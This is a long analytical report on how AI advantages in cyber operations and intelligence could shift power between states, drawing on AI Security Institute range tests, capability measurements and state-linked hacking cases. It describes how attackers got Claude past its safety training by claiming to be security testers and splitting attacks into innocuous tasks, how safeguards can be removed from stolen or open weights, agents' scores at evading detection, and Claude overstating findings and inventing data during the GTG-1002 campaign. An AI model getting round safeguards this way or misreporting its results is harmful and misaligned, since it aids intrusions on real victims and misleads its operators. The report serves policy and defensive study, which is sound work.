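# How AI Advantages in Cyber Operations, Intelligence and Economic Decisions Could Shift Power Between States

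## What counts as an AI advantage between states

A state has an AI advantage over a rival when a lead in artificial intelligence lets it do something to that rival, or withstand something from it, that it otherwise could not. The lead may be in the models its companies build, the computers that run them, or the skill with which its officials and soldiers use them. Such a lead could matter early in cyber operations, intelligence and economic decisions, because much of the work in these fields is reading, coding, comparing and planning, and AI systems already do a good deal of that.

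Civilian inventions have shifted power between states before. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers meant it for commercial shipping, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. The paper argues that general-purpose advances of this kind, together with long-run economic shifts, have often changed the balance of power more than any particular weapon.

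Relative power is one state's ability to make another act, or stop it from acting, compared with the other's ability to do the same to it. The comparison matters because rivals often improve together. If two states each acquire software that doubles the speed of their hackers, both become more capable, but neither has necessarily gained on the other. US intelligence agencies expect something like this. Gabbard (2026) told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that both attackers and defenders will use AI tools to work faster and more effectively. Power also depends on the issue in dispute. A country that could repel an invasion may still be unable to make its neighbour lower a tariff.

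Comparisons of AI advantage most often involve the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. The United States also holds most of the world's AI computing power. These figures measure a country's AI resources but don't show whether its government can use them, since private firms build the leading American models. Around the turn of 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while Claude was still supporting US military operations in Iran.

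### Which AI systems are in scope

An AI model is a program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs such as text into outputs such as text, code or predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, from general-purpose AI, which can do many. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a frontier model may no longer be one a year later.

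An agent is a model that has tools and a goal and carries out many steps by itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as able to create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents with little or no human oversight. This matters for cyber operations and intelligence because breaking into a network or investigating a foreign company takes a long series of steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A person using a chatbot that answers one question at a time has to manage those steps themselves.

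Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A government that cannot build a frontier model can run an open-weight one on its own computers, where no foreign company can cut off its access and its engineers can remove the safeguards.

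The arguments below concern general-purpose models and agents that fall short of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, but he adds that it "is not a given" and that other researchers are more sceptical. The arguments also exclude narrow military software, such as the image recognition in a drone or the guidance that steers a missile in its last seconds. Pruet and colleagues make the same distinction between general and narrow systems, although they note that it is becoming less clear as general models take over specialised jobs.

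### Four uses of a cyber operation

In a cyber operation, a state enters or interferes with computers that belong to someone else. It often gets in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an intruder do what the owner did not permit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The intruder can use its access in different ways, which affect relative power differently.

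Espionage means copying information while leaving the system running. Its value depends on what the state learns and whether anyone acts on it. Theft brings in money directly. North Korean hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and US agencies believe the money helps fund the regime and its strategic weapons, according to Gabbard.

Disruption stops a system from working or makes it work badly. *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works* (Joshi, 2026) recounts a July 2026 warning from US authorities that attackers had manipulated industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves, in water, energy and municipal systems. The attacks interrupted operations and caused financial losses. *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign...* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a similar campaign, in which hackers linked to Iran are targeting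 exposed control systems in the United States and Britain and have moved from one manufacturer's equipment to that of several.

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's systems in peacetime for use in a later crisis. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government ties to the Chinese state. In a joint advisory in February 2024, three US agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt or destroy infrastructure if a major crisis or conflict broke out (CISA, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*). The targets included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, added that the hackers had been inside some networks for years. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) described a wider shift in Chinese activity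 from espionage to pre-positioning.

The American agencies based that judgement on their work at organisations the group had broken into, where they could observe the group's access but had to infer its purpose. An intruder who copies files can often use the same access for sabotage later, so a victim may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Pre-positioned access is also awkward to use for pressure. It does no harm until someone uses it, and a state that reveals it to threaten a rival gives the rival a reason to find and close it.

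### From raw information to a decision

Espionage by computer is one way to collect intelligence. AI could change how fast or how well a state understands its rivals at this step and at the three that follow, which are processing, analysis and delivery to a decision-maker. These four are the middle steps of the six-step cycle in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, which begins with planning and ends with evaluation. *What is Intelligence?*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the American agencies, has a slightly different list.

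When an intelligence agency intercepts a telephone call between two foreign supply officers, the interception is collection. Agencies also collect intelligence by photographing bases from satellites, talking to human sources and reading the local press. Processing makes the recording usable by decoding it, translating it and storing it where analysts can search for it. In analysis, someone compares the call with other evidence, such as satellite images and shipping records, and judges whether the officers are supplying an exercise or a real deployment. Delivery gives that judgement to a minister or commander in a form they will read and early enough to act on. The American president's daily briefing is one example.

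Real intelligence work is less orderly than this. Analysts notice gaps and ask for more collection, and a finished report often prompts new questions from its reader. The sequence still helps locate bottlenecks. Software that translates a thousand calls an hour will mostly add to the backlog if ten analysts have to read the results, and a correct warning has no effect if the minister does not believe it.

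### The chain from capability to behaviour

Every claim about AI and the balance of power depends on three steps, none of which is guaranteed. First, a technical capability must give an organisation an operational advantage, meaning that the organisation can do its actual job better than before. That advantage must then change the relative power of states. Finally, the change in power must alter what states demand, what they concede, or whether they threaten or fight.

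Example – the cranes at the port

Two invented countries, Estmark and Corvia, claim the same fishing ground. An AI agent belonging to Estmark finds a flaw in the software that schedules the cranes at Corvia's main port.

This capability gives Estmark no operational advantage if its cyber command needs four months to get legal approval and the port updates its software in the third month. Suppose instead that the command gets in before the update and could stop the cranes for a week. Relative power still does not change if Corvia can send its cargo through another port, or if it has equivalent access to Estmark's harbours and can retaliate in the same way.

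Suppose, then, that Corvia has no second port and no way to retaliate. Estmark has gained power over Corvia, but Corvia may not change its behaviour. Its government may not know about the threat, or may decide that the fishing ground is worth a week with its port idle, and so leave its patrol boats where they are.

The same chain applies outside cyber operations. A finance ministry gains nothing from an excellent forecasting model if the forecast arrives after the cabinet has chosen its sanctions.

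Practitioners worry most about the step from capability to operational advantage. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it, and compared an unprepared force to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. The paper gives a rough measure of this gap in February 2026, when the United States had more than five million AI chips, enough to generate in a day several times the text of all the books ever written. Yet output on that scale had not changed a nation's foundations of power, either because the models were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right methods.

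By July 2026, new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, according to Bengio and colleagues. This figure doesn't show who benefits, because a list of flaws is as useful to engineers repairing them as to intruders exploiting them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institutes RAND and Perry World House, James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive lead in wealth and conventional arms from AGI could not safely invade a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. A disarming strike would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or find other ways to deliver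 its weapons. If this limit holds for AGI, it should hold more firmly for weaker systems. Fearon's argument does not rule out smaller gains, since a state can extract trade terms or a diplomatic concession without an invasion.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that fears its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Tests of what a model can do will therefore not always predict how governments will respond to it.

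### Three pathways to a shift in power

Pruet and colleagues sort the possible effects of AI on relations between states into three pathways. One concerns the ability to project force and to deter attacks by making them look futile or too damaging to the attacker. AI might lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or produce better strategy than human planners can. The paper gives most attention to military science. It avoids forecasts, but in its main illustration, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, putting submarines that depend on staying hidden at risk. Pruet and colleagues also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who suggest that AI could slow science if better predictions lead researchers to keep flawed theories for longer.

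AI could also shift power between states by changing the resources that make a nation powerful. Whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing could make discoveries decisively faster depends partly on whether AI improves gradually, abruptly or unevenly. But a country that puts too much into the wrong kind of AI could lose ground to one that invested more wisely. The paper proposes two measurements that governments could track. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time between a decision to use computing for a national purpose and when that capacity is running. A country could score well on the first and still be slow in an emergency if its computers are scattered among companies with no ties to the armed forces.

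The remaining pathway is a state's understanding of its competitive environment, which includes intelligence, the speed of decisions and how well secrets can be kept. Poor awareness can lead a government to attack out of fear or to miss a slowly building threat, but good awareness can also lead to war by convincing a government that it would win.

Cyber operations fall under more than one of these headings, since sabotage is a use of force and espionage contributes to understanding. Economic decision-making has no pathway of its own. The paper treats economic strength mainly as a matter of computing and other resources, and includes little on how a finance or trade ministry might make better decisions.

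The paper draws on published research and interviews. Its acknowledgements list eighteen interviewees, including former Pentagon and White House officials, retired generals, directors of nuclear weapons laboratories and OpenAI's own chief economist. All of them come from American institutions, so the paper cannot show how officials in Beijing or Moscow see the same questions. None of the interviewees expressed confidence that they could predict how AI will affect international security.

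The authors also work for OpenAI, which sells the technology, and one of them, Josh Achiam, is its "Chief Futurist" (*Introducing Our Chief Futurist*). OpenAI stands to gain if governments come to regard computing as a vital national resource and work closely with AI companies, and the paper recommends close collaboration. But the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, as Segal points out, and an outsider would struggle to write the paper's list of technical unknowns. That list is a better guide than the submarine scenario, which assumes a tenfold acceleration instead of demonstrating it.

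## How well AI agents can break into computer networks

AI agents can now break into some simulated company networks without human help. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardest network it had built. The model reached its target in all twelve attempts. GPT-4o, a leading model in August 2024, completed fewer than two steps of a 32-step attack on average, on a much weaker network.

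Tests like these measure technical capability. Whether that capability would give a state an operational advantage depends partly on how closely the simulated network resembles one the state would want to break into.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker works out what computers and software the target has and which of them can be reached from the internet. The attacker then gets in, perhaps with a stolen password or through a vulnerability. The first computer it enters is rarely the one it wants, so it moves through the network and collects permissions until it controls the right system. There it copies files, stops a machine or leaves a hidden way back. It has to avoid detection throughout, and if it wants to return months later, it must also keep its access while the owner updates software and changes passwords.

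AI agents are better at exploiting vulnerabilities and attacking across a network than at avoiding detection. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 22 short tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time at simulated attacks across a network and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52 percent of the time at avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, had scored 94, 85 and 51 percent on the same three kinds of task, so the newer model had hardly improved at avoiding detection.

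Short tasks don't test how well a model can link the stages of an operation. Irregular also ran ten longer scenarios in which a model has to plan an operation, adapt it and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, against 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Most such tests end when the agent reaches its objective, so they give little evidence of whether an agent can keep access for months, which pre-positioning requires.

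### How a cyber time horizon works

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of cyber task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. To estimate it, testers time experts on tasks of very different lengths, then run the model on the same tasks and plot its success rate against the human time. Models usually solve the short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer, so testers can fit a falling curve to the points and read off the task length at which it crosses 50 or 80 percent.

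METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, uses a logistic curve, which can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes an expert time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of three hours has an 80 percent horizon of 45 minutes, so comparing horizons at different success rates is misleading. A 50 percent success rate suits an attacker who can try many targets and accept failures. A state that wants to break into one particular network needs a rate closer to 80 percent, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

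AISI's tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and that the times for the rest are expert estimates. The longest time is 12 hours. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under that limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That time has no fixed relation to how long the model runs, and the estimate applies only to tasks like those in the collection.

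### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The table below shows AISI's estimates alongside Lyptus's results, which come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

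| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Earlier models | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

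The recent estimates are close to one another but not fully independent, because the testers use similar methods on many of the same models. Each trend is based on only a few models, but when AISI left out one model at a time, its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth. This was partly because the test had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. When a model solves nearly everything, testers can tell that its horizon is long but have too few failures to estimate how long.

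The token limit also holds the estimates down. Lyptus Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 percent horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. If horizons double every 5.7 months, the models themselves would take about ten months to improve that much. AISI keeps its limit because without one the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but a state attacking a valuable target has no reason to stay within it.

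### Tests on whole networks

Unlike the separate puzzles used to measure time horizons, a cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. An early mistake can block everything after it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from AISI, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges.

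"The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. That is more than two-thirds of the steps, but an expert would need only about six of the 14 hours to get that far, because the later steps take longer.

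The other range simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. As of February 2026, even the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. For a state that wants to threaten a rival's infrastructure, this is the more relevant of the two results.

Performance soon improved. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Mythos Preview improved through an update to the same model, so a government that tracks only new releases could miss a jump of this size. However, both ranges were small and undefended, and the agent started with access to the network, which made them easier.

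### What more computing buys

The same AISI paper found that each tenfold increase in the tokens used on an attempt adds roughly the same number of completed steps on the ranges, on average, though that number varies by model. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59 percent, which on an average of 9.8 steps would be about six more. If the pattern continued, another six steps would take a billion tokens. The paper found no point at which the gains stopped.

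*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* adds that the operator needs no particular technical skill to get these gains. An agency short of experienced hackers could therefore partly compensate by spending more on computing, at least on targets like these.

The logarithmic relationship also limits the advantage of having more computing. If two states use the same model and one has ten times as much computing, the state with more computing gets a fixed number of extra steps in any single attack, which may or may not be enough to finish. Its larger advantage is probably that it could attack ten times as many networks at once, with the same amount of computing for each. That helps most when many different targets would serve its purpose.

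### Zero Energy

AISI meant its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. Unlike The Last Ones, it contains no weak route that AISI put there for models to find. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a company network whose designers had modelled likely threats and submitted their plans to a security review.

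The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Corporate, management and research systems sit in separate zones. Administrators have a dedicated computer for sensitive work, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details. Its task is to gain administrative control of the research zone, and it gets no hints about how to do so.

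AISI tested three OpenAI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
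| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Some coverage contrasted that time with the five months AISI took to design, build and secure the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Without a human team attempting the same attack, nobody knows how much faster the model is than people.

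A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. At that price a billion tokens would cost $2,300, which any government would pay for a target it cared about. The price of an attempt will therefore not give rich states an advantage over poor ones, although access to the model might.

AISI was also struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz notes that AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. An agent that does its own research may find a way in that nobody has described before, so preparing for known techniques may not be enough to stop it.

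OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers that its results support the Critical rating OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, and they fit the second definition best.

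The agents' underlying improvement may have been smoother than the jump from no successes to a perfect score within a few months suggests. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets only one try at each. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of steps would finish about 3 percent of its attacks, and one that succeeds at 99 percent would finish about 72 percent. Real agents can retry, so the effect is weaker in practice, but modest gains in reliability still produce large gains in success on long tasks. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

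Even so, Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the people who built the range had expected it to hold for much longer. Thesis9 reports that the institute has raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

### From the range to a real network

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on the Zero Energy network. If its true success rate there were below 78 percent, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than one time in twenty. But repeated attacks on one network can't be used to estimate how many others the model could enter, because that depends on how those networks differ from Zero Energy.

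AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, which make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal or foreign agency using the public service would therefore probably achieve much less than the models did in AISI's tests.

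This objection is weaker for some governments. A state whose own companies build the model may be able to arrange access without the usual refusals, and OpenAI already gives approved security users a more permissive version. A state that stole the model's parameters could try to remove the safeguards itself. The safeguards could therefore widen the gap between the developer's home country and a rival that has to use the public service, until the rival has a comparable model of its own.

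**Defenders.** Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond. An agent could make mistakes that set off alarms and still not be disconnected. On a monitored network, staff would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra, though the fastest run was short enough to finish in one night.

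How much detection matters depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who has already moved the money, or a saboteur who has already stopped the pumps, may not care about being detected an hour later. But espionage and pre-positioning lose most of their value when the victim finds the intruder, so Irregular's 52 percent score on evasion is most discouraging for those uses. Zero Energy provides no evidence that newer models hide any better.

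A configuration error in the range let the models reach protected internal systems directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the network's outward-facing computers first. The models still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, which security engineers call assumed compromise. The test therefore shows that the models can go from a foothold to control of a well-designed network, but not whether they could have gained the foothold themselves. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

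Gaining initial access to a network is often the easier part of an intrusion. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) briefly describes incidents over the summer of 2026 in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents suggest that many ordinary organisations would fail to keep an agent out. They are weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a defence ministry or a nuclear plant, where the outer defences may be the strongest.

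The range also differed from real networks in ways that made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect login credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked software updates issued from September 2026 onwards. Other differences made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, and a small network with no real users offers fewer ways in than a large one with old equipment and careless employees. The range also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, and their absence could have made the attack easier or harder.

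AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. That is a fair description of the models' abilities on this range, but the findings are not a minimum for real networks, where an active security team could push the success rate well below what AISI measured.

Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware products with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63 percent of the challenges that Irregular had graded as easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. It solved none in the most difficult grade, "Elite". The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human judgements of difficulty do not reliably predict what an agent will find difficult.

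In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of its layers of protection, and a real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past that layer. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

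This seems to contradict AISI, which calls Zero Energy a hardened network, but the two testers probably mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy follows standard good practice for a company, while Irregular's hardest challenges are individual products that it expects to resist nearly all attackers. An agent can take over a well-run network by finding a way around its strongest component. For a state choosing targets, the combined evidence suggests that an unaided agent can now break into a wide range of organisations if nobody is monitoring their networks, but that a smaller group of systems can still resist it.

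### The NCSC's reading of the result

The NCSC responded on 1 December 2026, the day AISI published, with a statement by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The agency calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warns against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the statement's main judgements.

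The NCSC goes further than AISI by considering real networks as well as the simulated one. It thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two British security standards. It also expects that victims could probably detect such attacks, though they would have little time to respond if an agent finished overnight.

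The NCSC helped review the range's design, so its statement is not an independent check on the test. But it has long experience of how British organisations defend themselves, which AISI lacks, so its view of the weaker networks deserves weight. Its phrase "a proportion" could mean anything from a few percent of companies to most of them. For relations between states, it matters more which networks are in that group, because a rival gains much less from being able to enter a thousand small retailers than from being able to enter the company that runs the electricity grid.

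The agency tells organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It advises them to take systems off the internet where they can and to install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days. It also expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027.

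## What state-linked hackers have done with AI and what it gained them

State-linked hackers have used AI agents against real companies and government agencies since at least September 2025. Unlike most cyber ranges, the targets' networks had users and staff, and the hackers wanted something from them. These cases therefore give some evidence of operational advantage, which tests on simulated networks can't.

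Most of the published cases involve China. This may partly reflect who publishes them, since Western companies and officials have little reason to expose hacking by their own governments. There is less public evidence about Russia. Ukraine's cybersecurity agency warned in the summer of 2025 that Russia was using AI to direct some of its attacks, according to the American think tank FDD (2025).

Attribution, or working out who is behind an intrusion, usually depends on indirect clues such as reused malware, rented servers and the choice of victims. Analysts' labels differ in strength, since "China-based" describes only the hackers' location, while "state-sponsored" means that a government directs or supports them.

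### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, closed the group's accounts and alerted victims and authorities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

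The hackers had built software that split an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine security work on its own. They also told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, which got past its safety training for long enough to launch the campaign. They mostly used ordinary open-source tools and put their own effort into connecting these to the model. In a later analysis of misuse, Anthropic concluded that the software the hackers had built around Claude set the group apart more than the number of techniques it used.

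People chose the targets, approved main steps such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and using stolen logins, and decided what data to take. In between, Claude mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen logins on other systems. It also searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. Extracting a database took 2 to 6 hours of work by Claude and 5 to 20 minutes of a person's time.

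At the upper end of those times, a person spends about one minute for every 20 that Claude works, so one operator could supervise around twenty intrusions at once if the results were reliable. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check all its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

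The hackers took login details, system configurations and other operational data. At one technology company, they had Claude look for proprietary information. Anthropic also found signs that the hackers handed lasting access to other teams once they had collected what they wanted. Anthropic does not name the victims or describe the stolen material in enough detail for an outsider to judge what it was worth to China.

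Other security researchers soon questioned the account. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), an article for the technology site Ars Technica, Goodin quoted Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others compared Claude to hacking tools that have automated parts of an attack for years. Anthropic also corrected an early statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

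Anthropic's report does not give the evidence for Chinese sponsorship, and it contains no server addresses or similar traces that would let other defenders look for the same group. It also does not define the "tactical work" of which it estimates AI did 80 to 90 percent. If the estimate counts individual actions, people could have done only a tenth of the work and still made every important decision. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders and uses the report to recommend AI for defence. But it was embarrassing to admit that spies had used its product, and only Anthropic could see how they had used it. The break-ins probably happened much as the report describes. The 80 to 90 percent estimate is less certain, and accepting the claim of state sponsorship requires trusting Anthropic.

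### Thirteen servers in Hong Kong

In June 2026 researchers at Hunt.io, a security company, found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the hackers' logs. This evidence came from the hackers' machines, so it does not depend on an AI company's account of its own product.

*Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), SC Media's summary of the findings, reports that the hackers used Claude Code and a Chinese model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, to find ways around defences, adapt existing attack code and create fake web pages to steal people's logins. They also had custom malware and a control system that researchers had not seen before. The tasks they gave the models suggest that AI played a smaller role than Claude did in GTG-1002 and that people still connected the stages of the attack.

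In Thailand the hackers stole employee data from a government administrative system. In Afghanistan they broke into the government's system for citizens' complaints, which exposed login details and code. They attacked a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms firm in Taiwan, along with financial companies in Europe, Australia and Asia. In the United States, Hunt.io saw only reconnaissance.

Hunt.io's researchers considered the campaign consistent with hackers based in China, a weaker claim than Anthropic's. An intelligence service would want information from Taiwanese industry and neighbouring governments. Breaking into a payment platform looks more like crime, although some Chinese hacking groups have both spied and committed crimes.

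Using two models also made the campaign harder to stop. Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002 by closing its Claude accounts, but it can't block a group's access to DeepSeek.

The security company Bitdefender judged that the hackers behind another Chinese espionage operation, SilkParasite, did the engineering themselves and used AI to work faster. The operation had targeted Central Asian governments for nearly a year. According to Greig (2026), in *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*, Bitdefender found 65 infections with the most common of seven malware families. That malware communicated through a shared Google Drive folder, so its traffic looked like ordinary office work. Bitdefender found signs of AI in two of the lure emails and in the malware's code. It expects capable groups to keep AI away from parts of an operation where mediocre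 work could expose them.

### ARTEX and the American agencies

ARTEX is a program that turns a general-purpose AI model into a hacking agent. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and a program like ARTEX to the rest of the car. A Chinese engineer released ARTEX in August 2026 so people could test their own defences, and hackers adapted it for attacks. The engineer denied responsibility for the hackers' crimes and took the code down in October, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating.

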